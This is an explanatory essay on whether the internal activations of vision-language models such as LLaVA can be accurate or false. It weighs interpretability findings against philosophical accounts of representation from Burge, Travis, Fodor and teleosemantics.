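# Can the internal states of a neural network be true or false?

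## Internal states of vision models and the ways something can be right or wrong

A vision-language model takes in a picture and some text and produces more text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about the picture. It is a neural network: it passes long lists of numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. Researchers in interpretability, who study the insides of such networks, often describe these intermediate numbers in ordinary words. They may say that a network has "dog" at layer 12, or that it registers a lamp that is not in the room. Such descriptions suggest that the numbers themselves could be correct or mistaken, independently of the model's answer. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how the networks work and partly on older philosophical distinctions about what it takes for anything to be correct or mistaken.

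### From photograph to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists them as a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors (ordered lists of numbers); a language model, which does most of the later processing and generates the text; and a mechanism that connects the two. LLaVA, an open model that interpretability researchers often study, has this structure. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original design, which used a single learned matrix as the connection. In the worked example here, the seven-billion-parameter version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5, receives a photograph of a horse standing in a field at dusk and the question "What animal is in the picture?"

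Software first crops the photograph to a square, shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. At this point, each patch is 588 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. Suppose the horse covers about sixty patches. One from the middle of its flank is a nearly even dark brown, and its 588 numbers could just as well come from a patch of barn door in the same light.

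The patches then go into the vision encoder, a network called CLIP, which has 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). At every layer, a process called attention updates each patch's vector with information from all the others, so the vector for the flank also comes to depend on the legs, the mane and the grass. The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. A small connecting network converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 in the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

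Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, set out what happens next. The 576 image vectors go into the language model in a row, followed by the vectors for the words of the question. Each of the language model's 32 layers updates every vector by addition:

new vector = old vector + what attention brings in from other positions + what a further small network computes at that position

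In the language model, attention runs only from later positions to earlier ones. The image comes before the question in this layout, so the vectors over the horse are the same whether the user asks about the animal or the weather. At the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. If the model works as intended when asked about the animal, "horse" gets a high probability and appears in the answer.

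An internal state is the pattern of activations (the numbers) at some layer and position of a network while it processes an input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, uses the term because it leaves open whether the state stands for anything. In LLaVA-1.5, the horse photograph produces more than 32,000 internal states at the image positions alone, 576 for each of the 24 encoder layers and 576 for each of the 32 layers of the language model.

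The nearest published case to the horse is in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), which took LLaVA's state at image positions on a white plate and translated it at each layer into the closest word in the vocabulary. The early layers gave nothing informative, but from the middle layers on, the words were "plate", "white" and "round". A horse would presumably give similar results, though the depth at which such words appear varies from object to object. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and found that the model uses information from the object's positions in the middle to late layers to produce its answer.

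Other models use different layouts, which affects what one can say about a single state. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 vectors, so one vector covers a block of sixteen patches, which may include an ear, some sky and a fence post. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the image vectors separate from the text, and 12 of the language model's 48 layers look them up. A few recent models have no separate vision encoder and feed the raw patches more or less directly into the language model.

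No developer specified what any of these states should mean. CLIP's developers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, which sets a target for the pair but not for the vector at a single patch, such as the one showing the horse's flank. For *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built several vision-language models by training only the connecting network, based on how well the finished model predicted the words of a caption. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) train models that have no encoder and penalise errors on text only, so training shapes the vector at an image position only to the extent that text positions attend to it. Whatever that vector comes to be about, it does so by being useful for predicting words. In one of their models, the share of attention going to the image at layer 12 rose from 0.217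 early in training to 0.645 after a sudden drop in the error. They hypothesise that the image vectors were at first too uninformative to be worth attending to.

### What "represents a horse" means

Researchers run a network on many pictures, find a pattern that tends to occur when there is a horse and to be absent otherwise, and only then label the pattern as representing a horse. They also match states to words using one of several translation tools, whose results differ a good deal. Neo and colleagues considered the vectors that LLaVA's connecting network passes on meaningless as words. Krojer and colleagues, using a newer tool, found a fitting description for 68% of image vectors, averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied, compared with 24% using an older tool. Their standard was fairly generous, since a description could pass if it named something elsewhere in the picture,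 so "grass" might count for a patch of horse.

Machine learning and philosophy also use "represents" differently. Baker and colleagues write that in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something often counts as a representation of it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Philosophers usually require more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as a part of a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and so to drive suitable behaviour. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) points out that "representation" can mean either a mechanism that affects behaviour or something that stands for its target in the way a scientific model does. To avoid confusion,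 Duede calls a network's internal operations "learned transformations".

Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the pattern of numbers, from its content, which is what the state is about and how it presents that thing. For example, a state might be about a horse and present it as standing. Interpretability researchers tend to conflate vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects passages in which "feature" sometimes means a piece of the network and sometimes a dog's snout.

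The looser usage leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene from left to right. The wearer reaches to the left for an object that is on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system has got the object's location wrong. Yet their internal states carry exactly as much information about the object as anyone else's. Likewise, a state that occurred with every cow and never with a horse would carry excellent information about cows. To call it a mistaken horse state, we would have to show that it was supposed to occur with horses, and philosophers disagree about what could show this.

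Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors over an object and its immediate surroundings, on average about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. About 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned the object no longer did, so the model relies on those positions to name what is there. Showing that the network uses these states comes closer to what philosophers ask for, but it does not establish what would make one of them wrong.

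### Tree rings, thermometers, experiences, beliefs and witnesses

Familiar things go wrong in quite different ways, and the differences are easiest to see by asking who or what made the mistake.

Something can mislead us without being wrong itself. A narrow ring in a tree trunk is evidence of a dry year. If caterpillars caused the ring by stripping the leaves, a researcher who infers a drought has made an error, but the error is the researcher's alone, because the ring is just an effect of whatever happened to the tree. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a similar case, in which a car in the driveway misleads you into thinking that your neighbour is at home, though the car is not inaccurate.

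If a thermometer on a sunny wall reads 25 degrees when the air is at 18, the reading itself is wrong, because people made the device to show the temperature of the air. Any blame falls on the manufacturer who calibrated it badly or the owner who hung it in the sun. People can learn something from an instrument reading without anyone telling it to them, but the reading is right or wrong by a standard that comes from the purposes of the instrument's makers and users.

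When a visual experience is wrong, the error seems to lie in the experience itself. The encyclopedia's example is a person who unknowingly looks into a mirror and seems to see a red fish in front of them, when the fish is behind them. Many philosophers describe such cases using accuracy conditions, which are how the world would have to be for a state to be accurate. If someone looking across the field at dusk has an experience of a black horse by the fence, the experience is accurate if one is there. Accuracy can come in degrees. If the horse is chestnut, the experience is right about its place and shape but wrong about its colour. The person has done nothing wrong and need not be deceived, since they may know that dusk changes how colours look. Some philosophers deny that experiences have accuracy conditions. Travis, for example, holds that seeing only presents us with part of the world,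 and that mistakes begin with what we take it to be.

A belief is a clearer case. The belief that there is a horse in the field has the structure of a complete claim, so its accuracy conditions are truth conditions. It is true if there is a horse in the field and false if there is none, and if it is false, the believer is mistaken. But a state can have this kind of content without being true or false. A hope that there is a horse in the field has the same content as the belief, and nobody would call the hope false on finding the field empty.

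A witness who tells a court, "There was a horse in the road," is making an assertion, which means putting a claim forward as true in a way that others can hold the speaker to account for. The entry *Assertion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "There is beer in the fridge." Asking whether there is beer in the fridge expresses the same content without asserting it, which is why Frege and Peirce both insisted on separating a content from what someone does with it. In Peirce's account, a speaker who asserts something false is liable to a penalty unless they have an excuse. An assertion can therefore be wrong in two ways. An honest witness may make a false claim, and a witness who lies has done wrong even if the claim happens to be true.

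A witness also gives testimony, which is an assertion, or something close to one, that a hearer may accept on the speaker's word. A friend who tells you that your team won last night's game has testified to it, and you can believe it because she said so. Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Coady's demanding account, on which the speaker must have the relevant competence and must address people who need evidence on an open question. Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which the speaker intends to convey the information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that a hearer reasonably take an act of communication to convey it.

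### The question and four answers

Suppose the model answers "A cow", and that from the middle layers on, its internal states for the part of the image showing the horse are of a kind that otherwise occurs only with cows. The answer is wrong. Are the internal states wrong too, and if so, are they wrong in the way an experience, a thermometer or a witness can be?

One view is that internal states represent the world, as perceptual states are commonly thought to, and are inaccurate when the world is not as they represent it. A second view, which follows Travis, is that perception presents things without representing them as being a certain way. An internal state is then neither right nor wrong, and errors arise only in how a later stage or a person interprets it. A third view is that internal states are reports from one part of a network to another or to a researcher, and can be false as testimony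 can. A fourth view is that the interpreter supplies the content of an internal state, as with a tree ring or an instrument reading, so the state is right or wrong only under an interpretation.

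## The view that internal states represent and can be inaccurate

An experience can be inaccurate even when nobody has asserted anything, as with the fish in the mirror, but some experiences are neither accurate nor inaccurate. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher describe a man searching the desert for a scorpion, who mistakes a plastic scorpion for a real one and then sits on a live one. His visual experience of the plastic scorpion was inaccurate, but it makes no sense to call the pain of sitting on the live one accurate or inaccurate. Both experiences had causes, so having a cause is not enough to make an experience accurate or inaccurate.

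### Registering light and seeing a surface

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. An amoeba, for example, is sensitive to light. We could call its state accurate when light is present and inaccurate when it is not, but this would add nothing to an explanation of how the light affects the amoeba. Burge argues that explanations of human vision, by contrast, need the notion of accuracy.

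His argument starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye does not settle what is in front of it. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, describes the problem for surfaces:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share the surface reflects × share that gets through the air in between

The visual system receives only the product of a surface's reflectance and the light falling on it. A white card in a dim room can therefore send the eye as much light as a grey card in sunshine, yet people usually see a white card as white in both dim light and sunshine. Psychologists call this a perceptual constancy, meaning that a property looks the same although the stimulation changes. Size and shape show similar constancies.

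Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe a theory of lightness constancy on which the visual system treats the brightest patch in a scene as white and sets the other shades by comparison. This usually gives the right result, but in a scene with nothing white, the palest grey will look white. The same rule explains why vision is mostly right about surfaces and why it goes wrong in particular scenes, and both explanations have to mention the surface's actual shade. This is the best reason to think that perceptual states have accuracy conditions of their own.

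Nobody needs to apply the rule or draw a conclusion from it. Burge thinks the visual system follows its rules the way the solar system follows Kepler's laws, without representing them. A perceptual state also doesn't have to be a complete claim. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge compares its structure to that of a noun phrase such as "that brown body", which picks something out and characterises it. In *Perception* (2022), he develops a formal semantics for such states.

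Burge also insists that accuracy differs from usefulness, since an inaccurate state can be biologically successful. For example, an animal whose predator detector goes off too often may benefit if the false alarms make it stronger and more agile.

### Objections to Burge's criterion

Burge regards constancies as sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. Ganson and colleagues reject both claims. When someone looks at a nearby object, the eyes turn inward, and their angles determine the distance to the point where the lines of sight meet. The visual system can compute this distance by geometry, without assumptions about what scenes are usually like. Burge treats this as a clear case of perception and says that it involves a constancy, since a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all appear at the same distance. Ganson and colleagues reply that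 psychologists recognise no such constancy and that Burge's notion of constancy has become too loose. On such a loose notion, smell would involve a constancy too, since the juniper in a gin stays recognisable through slight dilution, but Burge counts human smell as registration rather than perception.

Some constancies also seem to occur without perception in Burge's sense. A fruit fly turns to follow movement around it, and its own turning makes the scene appear to move the other way. To avoid paralysis, the fly has to separate its own movement from the world's, but it can do this with signals from its own motor commands, without having to fill a gap in the data. Burge seems inclined to deny that such cases are real constancies, a denial that Ganson and colleagues consider ad hoc.

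Their most serious objection draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske and is about what accuracy is supposed to explain. A rat that has found food near white walls seeks out white walls because white has indicated food, and it would stop if white no longer did. An animal with a fixed, unlearned response would keep responding in the same way whatever its state indicated, so what the state means doesn't help explain the behaviour, even if a constancy mechanism produced the state.

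In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, Burge and Burge (2022) defend the broader claim that vision science depends on separating sensing from perceiving. They respond to experiments in which people took longer to tell an ellipse from a circle when the circle was tilted enough to cast an elliptical image on the eye. The experimenters had inferred that people perceive this "perspectival" shape as well as the real one. Burge and Burge point out that cues such as shading were weaker in the tilted condition and that people made more errors in it. In the first experiment, accuracy was 94.6% in the tilted condition and 98.5% in the easy one. In their view, vision science explains how the visual system uses an image that it senses but does not perceive to estimate things in the environment.

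This defence suggests a weaker view, on which constancies are good evidence of perception but do not define it. Judging distance from the angles of the eyes is also an estimate of something in the environment, and an estimate can be wrong whether or not it involves a constancy. The weaker view would still not answer the point about fixed behaviour.

Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that perception has the function of being accurate. Engineers have built surveillance systems that keep a camera pointed at a moving target without identifying it, and animal vision may similarly serve to guide action. Springle also cites evidence that constancy is often incomplete. Distant objects look somewhat smaller than they are, and children seem to learn to correct for this by reasoning between the ages of about five and ten. Scientists who study frogs discuss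 whether a response is appropriate, but rarely whether a brain state is accurate. Springle therefore suggests that perceptual states might have appropriateness conditions rather than accuracy conditions.

Incomplete constancy is weak evidence for this, because saying that vision underestimates a distant object's size already compares vision's estimate with the actual size. The argument about purpose is stronger. If a system exists only to keep a camera pointed at a moving target, we can explain its failures as bad steering without supposing that it represented the target in the wrong place.

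Adams and Maher ask why it should matter that constancy mechanisms respond to distant things. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur when there is no drop, yet Burge would not call a shiver inaccurate. They add that a constancy mechanism cannot adjust itself in response to its own errors. A standard can apply to it, as when someone says a window should be shut, but only something else can act on that standard. Adams and Maher conclude that constancy mechanisms have accuracy conditions only as parts of larger systems that can correct themselves. They do not require that every error be corrected, but the condition is still demanding, since many people would say that an animal incapable of learning could see a branch as nearer than it is.

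### What the criterion implies for vision models

A vision model, like the eye, has to recognize objects from ambiguous and changing input. A patch of a horse's flank can have the same pixels as a patch of barn door, and the pixels for the same horse change between noon and dusk. To name the horse at both times, the model needs internal states that stay similar while the pixels change.

Burge's criterion suggests testing a network with two photographs, one of a white card in dim light and one of a grey card in bright light. The pixels showing the cards should be the same in both, with enough of the surroundings visible to reveal the lighting. If the states at some layer are the same for both cards, they merely register pixel values. If they differ as the cards differ, and misleading surroundings shift them predictably, they behave like the perceptual states Burge describes. The predictable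 errors would be stronger evidence, because a network could get the ordinary cases right in many ways.

Passing the test would not settle what the model's states represent in the horse example. Burge thinks vision itself represents a fairly small range of properties, such as shape, colour and brightness, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. So even if a state counted as a perception of a brown surface, it might still be unclear whether it was a perception of a horse. Burge also attributes perceptions to whole animals, which use them to eat, navigate and escape. A model that only writes captions has no obvious counterpart to this, so on his full account it might contain constancy mechanisms without perceiving anything.

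Correlating with horses would not be enough for an internal state to represent them either. Burge and Burge note that properties of objects become easier to decode from neural activity in higher visual areas, but warn against equating this with perceptual representation. The same caution applies to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal states.

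Adams and Maher's requirement would be harder to meet. An outside procedure corrects the network during training, and after developers freeze the weights, nothing in the vision encoder changes in response to a mistake. Its states would therefore be wrong only by a standard that others apply to it.

### Horse, or horse or cow in poor light?

Even if internal states have accuracy conditions, we still need to know what those conditions are for a given state. Suppose a pattern of activations, H, appears when a model processes pictures of horses, so it is natural to say that H means "horse". If a picture of a cow at dusk also produces H, we would like to say that the model has misrepresented the cow.

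The simplest theory is that a state means whatever causes it, but on this theory a state can never be wrong. Cows in poor light are among the causes of H, so H means "horse or cow in poor light" and is accurate when such a cow causes it. The same applies to every other apparent mistake, because whatever causes it becomes part of the state's meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that any account of what neural networks represent has to solve it.

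It does not help to say that H means whatever it correlates with best. For any set of pictures,

P(horse or cow in poor light, given H) ≥ P(horse, given H)

because every horse also fits the longer description. If we choose content by how reliably H indicates it, the description that excuses the errors will always do at least as well. The problem is the same for the horse whose picture produces a cow state, which might mean "cow" or "cow or horse at dusk".

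Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise Fodor's own solution. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do painted mules, but the mules do so only because zebras do. Zebras would cause these thoughts even if the mules did not, so the thoughts are about zebras. We can apply this to H by imagining two changes to the training. If we had left out all the horses, H would probably not have formed, and dusk cows would not produce it. If we added many correctly captioned pictures of dusk cows, dusk cows might stop producing H while horses still produced it. The link to cows would then depend on the link to horses but not the other way round, so H would mean "horse".

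H might instead respond to any large, dark shape on four legs. Horses and cows seen at dusk would then produce H for the same reason, and neither link would depend on the other. H would mean something like "large, dark, four-legged shape". It would then be accurate for the cow, and the error would occur later, when the model turned H into the word "horse".

### Function, training and Swampman

Many philosophers turn to function for a solution. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts helped animals' ancestors survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A stopped heart still has that function, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it. Dretske and Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representation. If H has the function of indicating horses, it is in error when it occurs in response to a cow, however often this happens.

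The function still has to be specific enough to settle what the state represents. Balthazar discusses Karen Neander's example of cells in a toad's brain that become active when a worm passes and lead the toad to snap. A piece of cardboard of the right shape, moving in the right direction, also activates them, while food with a different shape does not. Neander concludes that the cells respond to small, elongated things moving lengthwise. On her theory, this is what their activity represents, so the toad's visual system is right about the cardboard, even though the cardboard isn't food. If we looked instead at how the activity helps the toad, we might say that it represents food and is wrong about the cardboard.

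We could test H in the same way, using a photograph of a horse in a living room and one of a brown sofa in a field. If the sofa produced H and the indoor horse did not, then according to Neander's theory, H would represent brown things on grass.

A network did not evolve, so its functions would have to come from training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that they can. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and settings that reduce them persist, much as useful traits do in evolution. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters, because both processes make it possible to distinguish success from failure. A network in training also resembles the rat in the maze more than an animal with fixed responses, since what its states indicate affects how later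 layers come to use them.

But training often rewards only correct words, as it did for the models of Krojer and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. Suppose that caption writers regularly mistook cows at dusk for horses. A state that appeared for cows at dusk would then help the model predict "horse", which is what training had selected it to do. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a similar worry about language models that tracking the world can be an efficient way to predict words. This is plausible for horses, because people mostly write "horse" when there is one. But it makes the state's function depend on the quality of the captions, and where the captions contain systematic errors, a state can be useful but inaccurate, as Burge said of evolution.

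If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can differ in what they represent. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" behaves as that person would, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. On a purely historical theory, none of his brain states represents anything. Many people find this hard to accept, since he would walk around a table as competently as anyone.

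The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match LLaVA's weights exactly. A network with those weights would describe the horse just as LLaVA does, but no training would have given its states a function. An ordinary copy of LLaVA seems different, because its weights come from the original's training.

Landau and Keren favour an answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to arise from learning and design as well as from evolution. Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing at first, but thinks they begin to represent things once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. This makes the result for Swampman easier to accept, since his states would soon represent things. It helps less with the accidental network, because without further training the network could not learn from success and failure, and could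 go on giving correct answers indefinitely without representing anything.

### Pixels, picture or animal?

A state with a function still has many causes. A horse reflects light onto a camera sensor, the sensor produces pixel values, and the pixel values lead to H. The view must explain why H represents the horse and not the pixels. Neander accepts that if a system was selected for doing one thing by doing another, it was selected for both. On this reasoning, a state has the function of responding to the light on the retina as well as to the object.

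The distality problem is to explain why an internal state represents an object rather than the pattern the object produces on the retina. Peter Schulte tries to solve it with constancies, which are stable responses to an object despite changes in its image. Balthazar reports that the toad's cells respond to an object one centimetre high whether its image on the retina covers 2 degrees or 32. No single retinal pattern is present every time, but the object is, so on Schulte's view the cells have the function of responding to the object.

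Balthazar points out that this works only if the patterns varied during the history that gave the cells their function. The same condition applies to training data. If a network had seen horses only from the left side, in the same studio light, a horse and one kind of pixel pattern would always have occurred together, and its training would give no reason to say that H represents one rather than the other. If it had seen horses from all angles and in all weathers, no single pixel pattern would be common to every case.

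One could still propose that H represents a long list of pixel patterns, all those that ever produced it during training, since at least one of them was present every time. Schulte rules out such lists by requiring that a state represent the most natural of the eligible causes. The philosopher Justin Garson objected that Schulte's solution is ad hoc on this point and preferred Dretske's. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the appeal to constancies against him. Balthazar argues that colour vision poses a further problem, because even a varied history of stimulation has some feature in common throughout.

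When a model learns from stored pictures, its states could represent either real objects or what the pictures show, an ambiguity that doesn't arise for toads. Suppose the training set includes paintings and computer-generated images with captions such as "a horse in a field". All of these pictures show a horse, but some involve no real horse. By Schulte's reasoning, the function of H would be to respond to pictures that show horses. H would then be accurate when the model is given a computer-generated picture of a horse, even though no such animal exists. This seems the most reasonable reading for most vision-language models, and it means that we should compare their states with what the picture shows. The states of a network that learned entirely from a live camera on a moving robot would more plausibly represent the animals themselves.

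### Whether a language model's activations have truth conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein make the most systematic case that the internal states of a network can be true or false. In the version published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026, they propose that activations refer to objects and have truth conditions. They take five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. They discuss text-only models, but most of the argument would also apply to vision-language models, and they note that images would give such models a more direct connection to the world.

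The states must carry information about the world. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes used its activations to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

The states must also affect what the system does. A probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, relying on information the model does not use. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when those moves were illegal in the actual game.

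Fodor also required that states interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT can predict moves for boards that no legal game could reach, which suggests that it has a general model of the game. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this may not show much about reasoning about the physical world, because Othello's rules are rather like a grammar. Their other evidence includes a network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by first memorising answers and then developing a general method.

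According to structural theories, relations among internal states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. After receiving examples that linked numerical colour codes to shades of red, GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, could choose suitable names for codes in the blue range. It must have already had something like a map of how colours relate.

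Finally, the states must result from a process of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein say training provides.

Of these conditions, only selection supplies a standard that a state could fail to meet, so the claim about truth conditions depends heavily on the premise about selection. The disjunction problem shows that a state can carry information about a board and affect the next move without any possibility of being false. Orderly reasoning does not determine what the reasoning is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein concede, because several different sets of properties can have the same structure.

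Suppose researchers change an activation in Othello-GPT to the kind that normally occurs when square D3 is white, although D3 is black. If training gave activations of this kind the function of occurring when D3 is white, the altered activation is false. But training rewarded the model for predicting the next move. An activation that tracked which continuations were allowed, given the moves so far, would have earned the same reward as one that tracked the board, because the moves determine the board and the two coincided in every training game. The training therefore gives us good reason to say that something has gone wrong with the altered activation, but much less reason to say whether it is wrong about a square or about a sequence of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument makes it likely that some activations can be in error, but it does not yet establish the conditions under which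 a particular activation would be true.

### When different models have similar states

If networks with different designs and training data all develop similar states, perhaps it is because those states match the world. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They suggest that as models grow, their states converge because the models approximate a single underlying reality.

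The evidence comes from measuring how closely different models' internal states align. K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the similarity between model f's states for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, and K_g(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the same measure for model g. The models are aligned if K_f and K_g are similar across many pairs of inputs, for example if both models have closer states for a horse and a cow than for a horse and a lamp. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models became larger and more capable, even between vision models and language models.

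Landau and Keren argue that alignment between models cannot show what their states represent, because alignment is itself a kind of correlation. Two vision models that both produce their horse states for cows at dusk could be perfectly aligned, and comparing them would not reveal whether both were mistaken or both had states that meant "horse or cow in poor light". The comparison also cannot show whether the states represent the depicted horse or the real one, since both models receive the same inputs. Alignment between a vision model and a language model is somewhat more informative, because a caption has no pixels, so what it shares with the image is presumably the scene. But if the person writing the caption mistook the cow for a horse, the caption would contain the same error.

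Some of the alignment may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations. When they controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren recommend studying which later parts of the network use a state during a particular task, and how the state contributes to the model's successes and failures. For H, this would mean finding out what the later layers do with it when the picture shows a cow at dusk, and whether the model would have answered correctly if those layers had received a different state. Experiments on vision models have begun to test for misrepresentation in roughly this way. However, these experiments rely on the assumption that a state presents the animal as being one way or another, and Travis denies that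 even human perception does that.

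## The view that perception presents things without saying anything about them

The philosopher J. L. Austin held that the senses are dumb, meaning that they do not tell us anything, true or false. He thought it was a mistake to speak of the testimony of the senses, as if our eyes could lie to us. Charles Travis takes up this idea in his essay *The Silence of the Senses* (2004), where he argues against the common view that experience represents something to the perceiver as being so.

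On Travis's account, seeing simply puts things in front of us. Someone looking across a field at dusk sees a horse, some grass and a fence. What they see can bear on whether a claim is true, such as the claim that there is a horse in the field, but the claim itself is not something they see. They have to judge whether it is true, and if they take the horse for a cow, the mistake is in their judgement.

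Travis accepts that experience can mislead us, but he thinks it can do so without being false. At dusk a horse can look very like a cow, and a visitor who knows that the farmer keeps cows may wrongly conclude that it is one. A car in a neighbour's driveway can also mislead us into thinking the neighbour is home, although the car isn't inaccurate. According to Travis, experience misleads us in the same way.

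### Four conditions on representation

Travis rejects a particular kind of representation, not every use of the word "represent". Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, labels the four conditions that Travis places on this kind.

The first condition, which Wilson calls Objectivity, is that the experience must represent things as being a certain way, so that it is right or wrong depending on how they are. Travis writes about truth and falsity, but some of his opponents think experiences have content that is not structured like a claim. Wilson therefore reads the condition broadly, so that any content with accuracy conditions meets it.

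The second condition, Face Value, is that there must be something the perceiver would believe if they simply accepted the experience. They can also reject it or withhold judgement, as someone might after knowingly taking a hallucinogenic drug. The experience must therefore represent things as being one particular way, although this can be vague or include alternatives, such as "a tomato or a red ball".

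The third condition, givenness, depends on the distinction between having something represented to you and representing it to yourself. A friend who tells you that there is a horse in the field represents that to you. If you instead infer it from hoofprints by the gate, you represent it to yourself. Both sides agree that people represent things to themselves whenever they form judgements and beliefs, but they disagree about whether experience also represents things to people before they have judged anything.

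The last condition, Availability, is that perceivers can recognise what their experience represents. Wilson considers this the most contentious of the four. Perceivers must grasp, perhaps only implicitly, how things would be if the experience were accurate, and that the experience represents them that way. They need not be able to describe the content or know whether it is accurate. This grasp must come from the experience itself, not from a belief they form afterwards. Otherwise they would find themselves with beliefs about their surroundings and no experience to weigh those beliefs against. Something like this happens in blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain respond to things they say they cannot see, but not in ordinary seeing.

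### The argument from looks

Travis argues that no experience can meet both Face Value and Availability. Wilson reconstructs the argument with four premises.

The first premise is that if experiences represented things in this sense, we could recognise what they represented from how things look. It assumes that this is the most plausible way to meet Availability. If someone asks how you can tell what your visual experience represents, it is hard to name anything other than how things look to you.

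The second premise is about what Travis calls visual looks, which are ways of appearing that different things can share. A lemon shares its characteristic look with a wax lemon, a lemon-shaped bar of soap and the front half of a hollowed-out lemon. If the soap looks like a lemon, a lemon also looks like the soap. An experience of something with this look could therefore represent a lemon, a piece of wax or a bar of soap, and would be accurate in different circumstances in each case. The look doesn't determine which of these it represents. The same is true of simpler properties. Something that looks blue also looks the way a white thing looks in blue light, and an oval looks like a circle seen at an angle. Visual looks therefore do not give an experience a face value.

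"Looks" has another use, as when someone watching golf says that it looks as if Pia will sink the putt. Travis calls these thinkable looks, and they do pick out one way for things to be. The third premise is that they depend on what the perceiver makes of the scene. In Wilson's example, Arvo sees what he takes to be a lemon. If he had had an indistinguishable experience of the same object in a chemist's shop, he might have taken it for soap. The object would look the same to him in both places, and only what he was inclined to infer would change. So a thinkable look belongs to his judgement and is something he represents to himself.

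The fourth premise is that no other kind of look is both wholly perceptual and specific enough. Too many things share any look that depends only on what is visible, so a look that picks out just one of them must depend on something else as well. If all four premises are true, we cannot recognise what our experiences represent from how things look, so experiences do not represent anything in Travis's sense.

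### How representationalists reply

A representationalist could say that the experience represents only that something looks lemon-like. The lemon, the wax and the soap would all make this accurate, so the representationalist would not have to choose between them. Wilson objects that we would learn very little about the object itself from such an experience. And if looking lemon-like is just an effect on the perceiver, then the experience could never be inaccurate, so it would not meet Objectivity.

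Alex Byrne and Berit Brogaard argue that Travis has overlooked phenomenal looks, which Frank Jackson tied to words for colour, shape and distance. They suggest that something may look blue or triangular without any implied comparison to other things. But a tetrahedron seen face-on also looks triangular, so these looks seem to have the same problem as the look of a lemon. Bill Brewer and M. G. F. Martin analyse phenomenal looks as comparative. On Brewer's analysis, something looks red if it is visibly similar to standard examples of red things, such as a ripe tomato in daylight. Wilson calls this a stand-off because it is still unsettled whether phenomenal looks are comparative.

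Susanna Siegel objects instead that looks were never supposed to determine what an experience represents. Most representationalists think something else does, such as the evolutionary history of the visual system. Wilson replies that Travis is asking how perceivers recognise the content of an experience, not how the experience came to have it. Evolution might explain why an experience represents a lemon, but people looking at a lemon have no access to their evolutionary history. In a 2014 review of Travis's collected essays, Wilson adds that if the content perceivers recognise could differ from the content the experience has, we could be mistaken about how things appear to us, and many philosophers think we cannot be.

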